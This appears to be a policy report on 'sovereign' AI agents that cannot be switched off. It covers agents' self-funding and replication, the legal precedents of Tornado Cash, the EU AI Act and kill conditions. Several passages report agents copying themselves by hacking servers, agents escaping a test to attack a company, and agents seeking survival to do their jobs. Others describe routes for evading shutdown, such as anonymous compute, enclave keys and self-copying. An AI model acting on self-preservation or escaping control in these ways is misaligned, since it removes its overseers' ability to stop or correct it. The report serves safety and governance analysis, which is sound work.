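In November 2026 Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report on what he calls "sovereign agents". Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarised his concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue during a task. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian account of the report, Hayum thinks an agent could become sovereign in three ways. Someone could tell it to survive, or it could become sovereign without anyone wanting that, either because someone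 gave it a task so long or difficult that it never finishes or because it concludes that staying in existence is the best way to do its job.

### How close they are

Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but they find large gaps in what agents can do. They report that a leading agent had a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects. Small errors early in a long job carry forward and spoil the result. Agents that rewrite their own strategies can lose abilities. No comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue against its costs, so nobody knows how close agents are to supporting themselves.

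The 2.5% figure dates from 2025, so it probably understates what current agents can do. Agents may be close to breaking even, judging by two other numbers in the paper. One developer reported that his agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and the AI company MiniMax reported that its model could run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, a week of nonstop running would cost about $168, leaving about $32 of the $200 for everything else. These are different systems, and both figures come from their makers, so they don't show that any agent has made a profit. But Qu and colleagues point out that an agent only needs to be profitable in one narrow field, or some of the time.

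Allen and colleagues also acknowledge that self-copying onto outside infrastructure "remains out of reach". In the studies they cite, models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. They could also do many of the separate tasks needed for setting up elsewhere, but not the whole sequence, and they struggled particularly with identity checks.

The survey's August 2026 edition still contains that statement, although *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had reported a contrary result in May. In test settings, several models broke into a vulnerable server and copied everything they needed to run onto it, and the copies then did the same to new targets. One chain crossed four machines on three continents without human help. Breaking into a machine avoids identity checks, so the result doesn't show that models can rent their own servers. It also doesn't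 show that they could spread across well-defended networks. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

Where an agent runs affects whether its developer can shut it down. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing. They ran some code on other companies' machines, but their models stayed on OpenAI's. OpenAI could therefore shut them down, and began doing so on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out. OpenAI could not have switched the agents off if they had been running on machines they rented with their own money.

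### Getting used to it

There is good evidence that early agents inspire later ones, but much less evidence that they make people accept the practice. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as evidence that legal risk will not deter everyone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* treats placing agents on such systems as an ordinary way for their owners to earn money, and mentions Spore.fun as a real example.

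Harmless agents have also drawn attention to the danger. Buterin publicly objected to Automaton within days of its launch, and Hayum uses Conway, the platform behind Automaton, as an example in his warning about national security. Nobody has measured whether such launches do more to alert people to the risk or to accustom them to it.

The worry about normalisation is more convincing when each new agent goes only slightly further than the last. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* describes an experimental blockchain agent and several possible extensions. If the agent could earn and spend its own money, its funder could no longer stop it by withholding payment. Keeping its key in an enclave would take another power from its operator, and a further extension would let it produce descendants. Each change looks modest, but together they would create an agent that pays for itself and reproduces,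 and its operator would lose the current means of halting it. The paper therefore requires that a system for voting to pause the agent be in place before anyone adds earning and reproduction, and it calls for a new safety analysis of the combination.

ITWeb describes the same pattern in business. A company could make four separate purchases, "each defensible on its own", that together let an agent earn money, hold it, rent computing and copy itself. If managers compare each purchase only with the one before, no single decision may look dangerous to them. On this view, an art project such as tee_hee_he, which gave its account back after a week, sets less of a precedent than an agent with a combination of powers that no earlier agent had.

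### Services that anyone can use

The shared-services claim has a plausible mechanism. The studies cited by Allen and colleagues found that identity checks were a particular obstacle to models setting up copies of themselves elsewhere. A computing market that accepts tokens from anonymous customers removes this obstacle for art projects and escaped models alike. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to depend on companies that sell computing and access to models for cryptocurrency, and find that such services are becoming more common.

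People who build unstoppable agents deserve more blame for some of the services those agents use than for others. Coinbase developed x402, and Google has its own payment protocol, because companies expect ordinary agents to buy things for their owners. Those protocols would exist even if everybody gave up on unstoppable agents. Enclaves also have other users. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing helps construct nearly half the blocks on Ethereum. Builders of unstoppable agents bear more responsibility for tools designed specifically to keep an agent's key from its deployer, or to move an agent to a new machine when its host removes it.

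An escaped agent might use an identity registry to look respectable, but people could also use the registry to warn one another about it. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum, lets agents publish their identities and reputations so that strangers can decide whether to deal with them. Allen and colleagues warn that these records may be inaccurate, that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and that whoever runs the agent can remain anonymous.

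Service companies can also turn customers away. Qu and colleagues suggest that these companies watch for unusual patterns of automated renting, make fully automated use more costly, and check for a human in sensitive cases. According to a Serbian news report, Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, Hayum wants new laws to strengthen identity checks and payment systems. These measures work only if somebody can refuse a customer. Deployers who want unstoppable agents have a reason to prefer markets where nobody can, and their business helps those markets grow. This is the clearest way a harmless agent could help a harmful one.

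### Competition to drop the off-switch

Suppose two companies sell trading agents and have 50 customers each. A company that removes its off-switch can no longer repair faults, which hurts it as much as losing 10 customers. But it also attracts 20 customers from its rival if the rival has kept its off-switch. One company's position, measured in customers, would then be as follows.

| | Rival keeps its off-switch | Rival drops its off-switch |
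|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its off-switch | 50 | 30 |
| Company drops its off-switch | 60 | 40 |

Each company does better by dropping the switch, whatever its rival does. Both then end up with 40, instead of the 50 they would have had if both had kept their switches. But if only 5 customers were willing to move, neither company would gain by dropping its switch. Competition therefore creates this pressure only if enough customers prefer an agent that nobody can stop.

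Customers who understand their own interests may not reward a company for dropping a switch that can only halt the agent and refund everyone, since such a switch doesn't expose their deposits to theft. But customers can't tell from a slogan such as Phala's "unruggable" which powers a deployer has given up, so they may reward a company for dropping a switch that would have protected them.

Developers who want to profit from their agents could either keep control over them or give it up. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent is likely to earn more over time if no single platform can suspend it. They also expect the earliest self-copying agents to share their income with their developers. If this income went through a shared wallet, the developer could still cut off the copies' money. If each copy instead kept its own wallet and paid the developer a kind of tax, the developer would profit without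 having that control.

Some organisations want less human oversight for reasons unrelated to customers' trust. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes plans, first uncovered by The Intercept, for agents that attack an enemy's network and copy themselves onto nearby devices. According to the project's description, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", and the agents should communicate with the Army as little as possible so that the enemy doesn't notice them. They should also destroy themselves when they finish, so the Army wants stealth rather than permanence. It is not publicly known whether a working tool exists. Even if every crypto developer kept an off-switch, that would not affect a programme like this.

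The competition claim currently has the least evidence. No study compares how much money people entrust to similar agents with and without off-switches. And *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, a paper by agent builders, responds to the prospect of a more independent agent by asking for a new way to pause it.

### Better models in old designs

The parts of an agent that make it hard to stop don't depend on how capable its model is. Someone could copy the published code of a weak agent, keep its wallet and hosting arrangements, and substitute a better model. Costanza's short list of permitted actions would restrict a better model too. Its own contract may be impossible to change, but anyone who copied the code could lengthen the list.

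Models are improving faster than the survey suggests. Allen and colleagues write that the length of tasks leading agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. That figure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated about four months, using a stricter standard of reliability.

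Over one year, task length would grow about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate, 8-fold at the four-month rate and 17-fold at the 89-day rate. Anyone who judges a design safe because today's models are weak would have to reassess it within months. According to Digi24, Hayum makes the same point about Conway, saying that AI agents had limited abilities when Conway launched in February 2026 but have advanced considerably since.

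Two obstacles slow this down. Companies that sell the most capable models can cut off an agent, so a builder who wants to avoid that risk must use less capable open-weight models. A more capable model may also need more computing power, which the agent has to pay for. But both obstacles shrink as open-weight models improve and computing gets cheaper, so they are more likely to delay the problem than to prevent it.

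People disagree about whether to limit the release of open-weight models. Novosti reports that Hayum wants the United States to lead international efforts to do so. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks the opposite conclusion is plausible, because he expects hostile agents to exist in any case and people may want more open-weight models to defend themselves.

### Is it going to happen anyway?

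Ball argued in September 2026 that agents nobody can switch off are inevitable. A capable agent with a long-term objective may have reason to protect its access to money, computing and copies of itself, because losing them would make the objective harder to achieve. Training could make one company's agents less likely to behave this way, but nobody can impose the same training on every AI company.

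Ball also expects some people to release such agents deliberately. Several, including some with considerable resources, have told him they intend to. Some see it as performance art, while others are convinced that computation is only mathematics and so can never be unsafe. Ball does not name them, and they may lack the ability or persistence to follow through. But if his account is accurate, public disapproval will not stop everyone. He suspects that people may one day regard these releases as crimes, or at least as grave sins.

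One reader answered that people at AI companies keep calling the danger inevitable while insisting that they can stop only if someone else makes them. This does not refute Ball's forecast, which could be right whoever makes it. But the forecast is a weak excuse for launching an agent, because a deployer who launches one on the grounds that "someone will do it anyway" helps make the forecast come true.

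It also matters what exactly is inevitable. Qu and colleagues write that centralised control over agents affects "prevalence, not existence". If each launch has a probability $p$ of producing an agent that lasts, the chance that $n$ independent launches produce at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose that $p$, the chance that a launch produces a lasting agent, is 1%. With 1,000 launches, at least one lasting agent is almost certain. With 500 launches, the chance is still over 99%, but the expected number of lasting agents falls from ten to five. Restraint could therefore halve the number of these agents even if nobody can prevent them altogether. Ball is very unsure how many there will be.

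Fewer launches would be less reassuring if a few agents could do enormous damage. Qu and colleagues compare these agents to early computer viruses and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. If a single agent could cause a disaster, reducing the number of launches would mainly delay it, giving people more time to prepare. Hayum's report recommends preparing in case prevention fails.

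Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents. He argues that a ban would shut out agents willing to do lawful work and push them into crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. He would prefer to give agents permanent identifiers so people could exclude the criminal ones.

He himself expects competition to drive pay for ordinary online work down to subsistence level, and describes crime as a sometimes lucrative alternative. Qu and colleagues also warn that crime may pay better. If it does, many agents might turn to it even where self-sovereign agents are legal, although the risk of exclusion would give them some reason not to.

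A ban would also deter some people from launching agents in the first place. Suppose 100 agents would exist without a ban and 20 of them would commit crimes. If a ban reduced the total to 15, there would be fewer criminal agents even if all 15 broke the law. If 30 remained and all of them turned to crime, there would be more. Ball's argument depends on a ban increasing the number of criminal agents, and he offers no evidence that an increase is more likely than a decrease.

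### What would show that deliberate building speeds things up?

Neither of the two most alarming events so far suggests that abandoning projects such as Spore.fun or Automaton would have made a difference. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without earning money or buying computing power, so they did not need the services that crypto developers have built. In the other, models copied themselves across test machines by breaking into them.

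Investigators could find more direct evidence by tracing what a harmful agent used. If an escaped or criminal agent were running Automaton's code, or hiding on a computing market that had grown by serving sealed agents, this would show that deliberate builders had helped it. It would not show how much they had helped, because the agent might have managed without them.

Experiments could help answer that question. Researchers could have the same model try to set up a copy of itself in a closed test environment, first where all the simulated hosting companies check identity and then where some don't. A much higher success rate in the second case would support the shared-services claim, while similar rates would suggest that these services make little difference. These experiments would not require anyone to release a sovereign agent, and Hayum recommends building secure environments for studying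 such agents.

The claim that competition would push builders to drop the off switch needs evidence about customers. A company could offer two versions of the same agent, one with a switch that can only halt it and return deposits, and one with no switch. If customers put similar amounts into both, builders would have little commercial reason to drop the switch. The results would be stronger evidence if customers first had to show that they understood the difference.

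Researchers could test whether people put stronger models into weak agents by tracking public copies of an agent's code. They could record how many people replace the model, how soon they do so after a better one appears, and whether they also remove limits on the agent's spending or self-copying. Private copies would not show up, so the count would be a minimum.

Normalisation is the hardest to measure because many things influence what people accept. Researchers could check whether hosting companies and investors relaxed their rules after a well-known unstoppable agent ran without causing trouble. If they relaxed their rules for ordinary agents just as quickly, the general growth of AI would be a more likely cause than the example set by unstoppable agents.

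## Who answers for an agent that nobody can stop, and what does the law require?

Suppose Heron, the hypothetical trading agent, buys a worthless token and praises it on social media. A follower who has never deposited anything with Heron buys the token because of the posts and loses her savings. She can't sue Heron, because the law does not recognise a program as a person with rights and duties. She has to find a human or company that a court would hold responsible for a part in her loss, and everyone she approaches has a reason to send her to someone else.

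### Many contributors, few defendants

In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong examine the systems an agent runs on and find, at every layer, a reason not to hold the provider responsible. Cable companies carry encrypted traffic without knowing what it contains, and the law often protects them for that reason. Validators confirm transactions without judging their purpose. Neither the owner of a DePIN machine nor the company that made its chip can see what an enclave on it is doing.

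Hu and Rong compare this with the "problem of many hands", the political theorist Dennis Thompson's term for harm that many people contribute to but for which none meets the usual conditions for blame. Thompson was writing about organisations, where an investigator can at least follow the chain of command, whereas the businesses an agent runs on may never have dealt with one another.

Hu and colleagues add the original developer, who may have given up control, and the members of any DAO that launched the agent. The company that trained the model might also be held responsible. Each could offer the follower an excuse, but a court would still have some power over most of them.

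| Party | Its likely excuse | What a court might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Has no control over the agent now | Punish the launch, if anyone can identify the deployer |
| Model maker | Published a general-purpose model and cannot recall the copies | Little about existing copies |
| Hardware maker | Cannot see or change what its enclaves run | Order it to stop vouching for certain chips, which would also hurt their other users |
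| Host | Cannot see inside the enclave | Order it to stop serving the agent, once someone has traced the machine |
| Token holders | Own a token and not the agent | Hold those who voted for or funded the harmful conduct responsible |

Some of these excuses are weaker than they sound. Ethereum lets validators leave transactions out of the blocks they propose, though Hu and Rong write that a validator who refused particular transactions would break the protocol's rules and face a financial penalty. After the United States blacklisted the mixing service Tornado Cash in 2022, many of the companies that assemble Ethereum's blocks left its transactions out. Others included them, so the service's users faced delays but could still use it.

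### Four reasons why regulation might fail

Hu, Rong and Tay (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, give four reasons why ordinary regulation falls short for these agents:

- territorial: the agent runs on a borderless network, so no country's laws fully apply to it;
- technical: its design resists control from outside;
- enforcement: regulators may find and punish the people who launched it and still be unable to stop it;
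- accountability: the agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime.

A court needs only a person or company within its reach, so the territorial reason is weaker than it seems. A Dutch court has tried one founder of Tornado Cash, and a New York court has tried another over the same software. The difficulty is that people can move. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) gives the example of Bitcoin mining, which moved to other countries after China banned it in 2021.

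How well an agent's design protects it from outside control depends on what the agent needs. Most agents built so far relied on a social media platform, a model company or a particular host, all of which a court can give orders to. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, reports that agents mostly pay in stablecoins, particularly USDC, because they need predictable prices. An order to the issuer to freeze an agent's tokens could therefore cut off much of its money. Wu also describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 that took the exchanges Coinbase and Robinhood offline within minutes while the blockchains kept running. Outside control is strongest over the companies that connect people to blockchains.

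An agent's lack of legal personhood matters little by itself. A dog isn't a legal person either, and the law makes its keeper pay if it bites someone. The problem becomes serious when no keeper can be found. As Wu notes, existing rules can assign responsibility when a company launches an agent, but it is unresolved who is responsible when an anonymous developer launches one on decentralised infrastructure.

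The enforcement reason is the hardest to answer. A court could order a deployer to shut down an agent, and the deployer might be unable to obey or to show that they had. One developer told Hu and colleagues that it is "technically very difficult to prove an agent has been irreversibly shut down", since a copy might start up elsewhere.

But punishment has other aims besides stopping the wrongdoing. Hu and Rong argue in their later paper that all four classical aims of criminal justice (retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation) fail against decentralised AI. As evidence that deterrence fails, they point to Tornado Cash, whose contracts kept working after a court sent one of the founders to prison. The example doesn't show this, because the threat of prison is meant to deter people who might write similar code, not to stop code that is already running. We can't tell from the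 old contracts how many developers have decided against launching something similar.

Their paper is more convincing where it distinguishes an accountability gap, in which regulators can't find anyone to hold responsible, from an incapacitation gap, in which they can find the right person but that person can't alter the system. An anonymous developer who keeps a working off-switch creates only an accountability gap, while a well-known developer who has removed the off-switch creates only an incapacitation gap and can still be punished.

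Hu and Rong conclude that regulation should move from rules addressed to people to limits built into the networks. A network might cap the resources an agent can use, for example. They compare this to a barrier down the middle of a road, which works even on drivers who have never read the traffic laws. They would accept such limits only if they are legitimate, transparent and open to challenge, and don't leave some people at the mercy of others. But they also accept that a law requiring safe design works by instructing the human designers, so their proposal changes which people the law addresses but still depends on there being people the law can reach.

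### Tornado Cash and the contracts without an owner

Tornado Cash mixes payments by pooling cryptocurrency from many users and letting them withdraw it to new addresses. Although it involves no AI, it is the closest precedent because its developers deliberately made its main contracts impossible for anyone to change or switch off, and courts then had to decide the legal consequences.

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022 and again, on revised grounds, that November, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports OFAC's finding that the service had helped launder more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a hacking group backed by the North Korean government. Six users challenged the sanctions in court with funding from Coinbase.

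OFAC had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that allows the government to block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. The case therefore depended on whether a contract that nobody controls is property. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* explains that the district court thought it was, deferring to OFAC's definition of property, and found that the DAO behind the service had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue.

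The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 26 November in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. It reasoned mainly that property has to be something a person can own. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a ceremony to permanently remove anyone's ability to update, delete or control the code. In the passage reproduced by the crypto critic Molly White, the court reasons that nobody can own the contracts because nobody can keep anyone else from using them.

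The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, which also deals with customers by itself. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), the appeals judges rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner. OFAC's regulations did not help its case either. The Yale Journal on Regulation describes how the judges went through the items the regulations list as property, from mortgages to merchandise, and found that a person could own every one.

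The judges also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, because anyone could still use the contracts. The court called OFAC's concerns "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury did not appeal. Its *Notice* (2025) to the Texas court records that the department took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The department cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" that such sanctions raise, and did not admit that they had been unlawful. Under OFAC's official notice (2025) of the same action, one individual's property remained blocked.

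*Van Loon* is a narrower ruling than its admirers sometimes suppose. The court interpreted one statute, which Congress could amend, and its ruling protects only contracts that nobody can change. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* adds that the court declined to rule on whether OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. An unstoppable agent that hires people, or answers to a DAO, might look more like an organisation than a set of contracts does.

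The sanctions were also more effective than the judges' remark about the hackers suggests. Hu and Rong cite a study by Cristodaro and colleagues (2025), which found that transaction volumes fell sharply because exchanges and other intermediaries obeyed the sanctions. Similar sanctions would probably harm an agent more. Tornado Cash's contracts can stay in place indefinitely without customers, because leaving them there costs nothing and each user pays the fee for their own transaction, but an agent has to keep buying computation. If exchanges refused its tokens and customers stayed away, it could run out of money unless it found people willing to break the law for it.

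### The people behind the code

Governments have had more success against the founders than against the contracts. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. US prosecutors accused his co-founder, Roman Storm, of helping to launder more than $1 billion.

A New York jury convicted Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion, and prosecutors want to retry him on both. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that those two charges carry up to 40 years in prison. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla in September 2025 to acquit him. She heard arguments in April 2026 but had not ruled by 25 August, when she set the retrial for 26 April 2027.

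*Van Loon* does not settle whether Storm ran a business around the contracts. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*, the sanctions charge is that Storm kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury sanctioned it. A deployer who launched an agent and did nothing more would be harder to convict on that theory.

Storm's lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court decision in which the justices held that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for providing a service that some customers used to pirate music. The comparison suits a mixer like Tornado Cash, because the thieves who used it chose to steal and launder the money, but it suits an AI agent much less well. If Heron promotes a worthless token, there may be no wrongdoing customer for the deployer to blame.

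The case also shows that the law can be applied selectively when a system has many contributors. Court documents revealed that Chainalysis, the analytics company that helped the government build its case, earned fees in 2022 by acting as a Tornado Cash relayer, a service that helps users withdraw money privately. Storm considers this a double standard. Chainalysis declined to comment on his case to The Block.

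### Does letting go remove liability, or create it?

The developer who told Hu and colleagues that "legally we remain responsible" based that claim on his team's control over whether the agent stayed live. Some developers will infer that a team without this control isn't responsible.

The law can hold people responsible for creating a danger as well as for controlling one. Someone who releases the handbrake of a lorry parked on a hill can't escape blame by pointing out that nobody was steering. Similarly, a team that launched an agent and gave up control could still have to answer for launching it.

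Giving up control did not protect the founders of bZx, a crypto trading platform, from American regulators. They handed the platform over to a DAO in 2021, and one of them told its community that they would then be unable to comply if regulators asked them to. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission fined the company and its founders $250,000 in 2022. In 2023 it won a default judgment against the DAO itself, which nobody had appeared in court to defend.

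*Van Loon* nevertheless gives developers a reason to give up control of their contracts. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) explains that the court distinguished contracts that an operator can modify from contracts that nobody can. Sanctions may still apply to the first kind. A careful developer who keeps a pause function to protect users could therefore face more legal risk than a careless one who keeps no control, which is a poor incentive.

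A court could correct this by treating the surrender of control as negligent in itself. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for carelessness that courts still use as a guide. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent:

$$B < P \cdot L,$$

where $P$ is the probability of the harm and $L$ is its size. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of developing a fault that costs strangers 1,000,000, and an off-switch would prevent 80% of that loss. The switch is then worth $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 40{,}000$. If paying a trustworthy person to hold it, and accepting the risk that they abuse it, costs 10,000, leaving it out is negligent. But if the agent can do no more than 100,000 of damage, the switch prevents an expected loss of only 4,000, and a deployer could reasonably do without it.

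On this test, an agent such as Costanza, which is limited to four actions, would be much easier to defend than one that can publish anything and copy itself. The deployer's motive would matter too. Wanting to reassure depositors would be a weak reason for leaving out a switch that can only halt the agent and return their money.

The test might not help Heron's follower, because courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness when a stranger has lost only money. She might do better to argue that the posts were fraudulent, but she would still have to find the deployer.

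### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring an off-switch. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act's high-risk rules have yet to take effect.

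The duty falls mainly on what the Act calls the provider, the person or company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The developer who launched Heron would be a provider. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority in their work, such as a bank that buys one to assess borrowers. Article 26 requires the bank to assign competent people to oversee the system. Providers outside the EU are covered if they sell into the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

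A provider who put a high-risk agent into use with no means of stopping it would normally breach Article 14 at that moment. The provider could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The fine would not stop the agent, so the enforcement problem that Hu, Rong and Tay describe would remain, but regulators could act before the agent hurt anyone.

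Article 14's weakness is that it covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and access to education. The list does not include trading tokens or posting jokes. None of the six agents launched between 2024 and 2026 was built for a listed purpose, so Article 14 probably would not have required an off-switch for any of them. Hu and Rong add that the Act's exemptions for open-source models are written for identifiable providers and do not address developers who use false names or agents that support themselves.

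A second European law, the Data Act, does require a way to switch off some smart contracts. Its Article 36, which began to apply in September 2025, covers those that carry out agreements to share data. They must have a mechanism to end or interrupt their operation, including internal functions that can reset the contract or tell it to stop. The vendor of the application is responsible for meeting this requirement or, if there is no vendor, whoever deploys such contracts for others as part of their business. The responsible party must also assess whether the contract complies and issue a declaration that it does.

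An immutable contract with no stop function of any kind could not meet this standard. But the article covers only contracts for making data available. It would apply if Heron's data supplier used a smart contract to sell market prices to the agent, but not to the contract that holds Heron's deposits. The requirement may also be repealed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, though the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree.

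### Laws that have been proposed

Recent American proposals on crypto software have mostly aimed to protect its developers. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Fights for Acquittal in Court*, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets, by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. In February 2026, members of both parties introduced a separate bill to protect people who write code from criminal prosecution. The DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group, had warned the court in Storm's case that a conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose software others later misuse.

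That fear is reasonable where developers have written a general tool. But a law that protected everyone who publishes code and keeps no control over it could also protect a person who launches an agent with money and a goal and gives up any means of stopping it. Lawmakers could avoid this by distinguishing between publishing software and starting it. Anyone could then publish Costanza's code, but whoever put a copy into operation would answer for that decision.

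In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The requirement would have covered only models and copies that the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to an agent running an open-weight model on someone else's machine.

A shutdown law for agents would have to cover anyone who launches one, whatever model they use, and apply before launch. It would be narrower than the complete ban that Ball opposes, since self-supporting agents could still operate lawfully as long as somebody could stop them. But it would do little about people who deploy agents anonymously. In those cases, the practical targets are the companies that supply hosting, payments and computation, which could be legally required to stop serving an agent once a court has identified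 it.

### A company with nobody in it

Another response is to give the agent a legal identity, so that its victims have something to sue. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, showed in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) how existing law might already allow this. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. Its operating agreement requires it to do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then resigns, leaving the program in control of a company with no members. The company could own property, sign contracts and appear in court.

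Many American statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for some time, and lawyers disagree about whether an operating agreement can prevent this. Bayern partly wanted to show how flexible company law already is. The attraction for people who deal with an agent is that they would know who had made a contract with them and whom to sue for breaking it.

Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, replied in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies would make AI more dangerous. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over human competitors because prison doesn't deter a program. Registration as a company would help conceal the program, since the people it dealt with would see an ordinary business. LoPucki also doubted that any government could control these companies. Officials often don't know who controls the companies they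 register, a company can move its registration to another state or country, and governments that compete for registration fees have little reason to turn it away.

LoPucki's argument is strongest against companies with no human controllers. Arbel and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Hu and Rong discuss, suggest an "algorithmic corporation" that AI systems operate but humans own. A victim could then sue the company, and its owners would have something to lose. Hu and Rong object that punishing the owners would still not stop an agent running on decentralised machines. They compare the owners to a "moral crumple zone", the technology scholar Madeleine Elish's term for a human operator who takes the blame for a machine they barely control.

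The objection is weaker if the owners profit from the agent and chose to give up control of it. Investors in a dangerous business accept some risk of losing their money, and that risk gives them a reason to insist on a safer design. The objection is stronger against making people owners without their informed consent, for example by treating everyone who buys an agent's memecoin as a part-owner.

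A company set up to represent the agent is also of little use if a court can't reach its assets. Suppose Heron's follower sued such a company and won. If its only asset was the wallet, and only the program in the enclave could sign a payment, no officer of the court could collect the money she was owed. Lawmakers could require such a company to carry insurance or keep a reserve in an ordinary bank account, where a court could reach it, before it could be registered.

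## Can the conditions for stopping be fixed at launch?

The developer of Heron, the hypothetical trading agent, could not obey a court order to shut it down, but could have written a kill condition into the code before giving up control. A kill condition is a rule that ends an agent when a stated event occurs, such as a large loss or the arrival of a set date, without anyone having to decide at the time to stop it. It has to be included from the start. A developer told Hu and colleagues that it is "very difficult to have a kill-switch inside a TEE", and they add that this is true unless someone deliberately builds one in.

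A kill condition is attractive because it can stop an agent by a public rule, without giving anyone a power to abuse. A person with an off-switch can demand money for not using it, bet against the agent's token before using it, or give in to a government's threats. All three depend on that person choosing when the agent stops. With a kill condition, users can read in advance what event will stop the agent, and nobody can choose the moment unless they can cause that event or falsify the information about it. Some conditions are much easier to manipulate than others.

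### A date or a budget

An expiry date is the simplest condition. Suppose Heron's contract accepts no trades after 31 December and then lets users withdraw their deposits. The contract needs only the date, which it can get from the timestamps on the blockchain's blocks. A program in an enclave is more vulnerable to tampering, because it may get the time from the machine it runs on, and the machine's owner could set the clock back.

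Almost nobody can bring an expiry date forward, but traders can exploit it. If Heron has to sell all its tokens by 31 December, other traders can sell the same tokens first and buy them back after Heron has pushed the price down. An expiry date also shuts down sound agents as well as faulty ones, and an agent that develops a fault in its first week keeps running until that date.

The posting bot tee_hee_he had a seven-day timer that ended its exclusive control of its X account but did not shut the bot down. A deadline can therefore return control to people without stopping the agent. This works better for an experiment than for a fund whose users fear the people who would regain control.

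An agent can be set to stop when its money runs out, as Sigil Wen's Automaton is. This condition requires checking only the balance, but other people can change that balance. Enemies can drain the wallet by sending the agent work that is expensive to process, and friends can keep topping it up, even after the agent has gone bankrupt.

A limit on total spending would prevent revival. If Heron could spend only 1,000 on computation over its whole life, a donation of 500 would not let it run any longer once it had reached that limit. But the limit would cover only payments from the contract that keeps the count. If a supporter paid for Heron's computation directly, or Heron earned money in a second wallet and spent it from there, the contract would not count that spending.

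### Permission that has to be renewed

A dead-man's switch shuts down an agent unless a human renews its permission at set intervals. The name comes from a handle that stops a train if the driver lets go. The agent needs only a valid signature before each deadline to keep running, and the person who signs can withhold the signature if a problem arises that nobody foresaw at launch.

That flexibility brings back much of the discretion that a kill condition is meant to remove. Whoever signs can stop the agent by not signing, so they hold a slow off-switch. If permission lasts 30 days, a signer who discovers a fault at a random moment waits 15 days on average for the agent to stop. This would be far too slow for a trading agent losing money by the hour, but might be acceptable for one that awards scholarships once a year.

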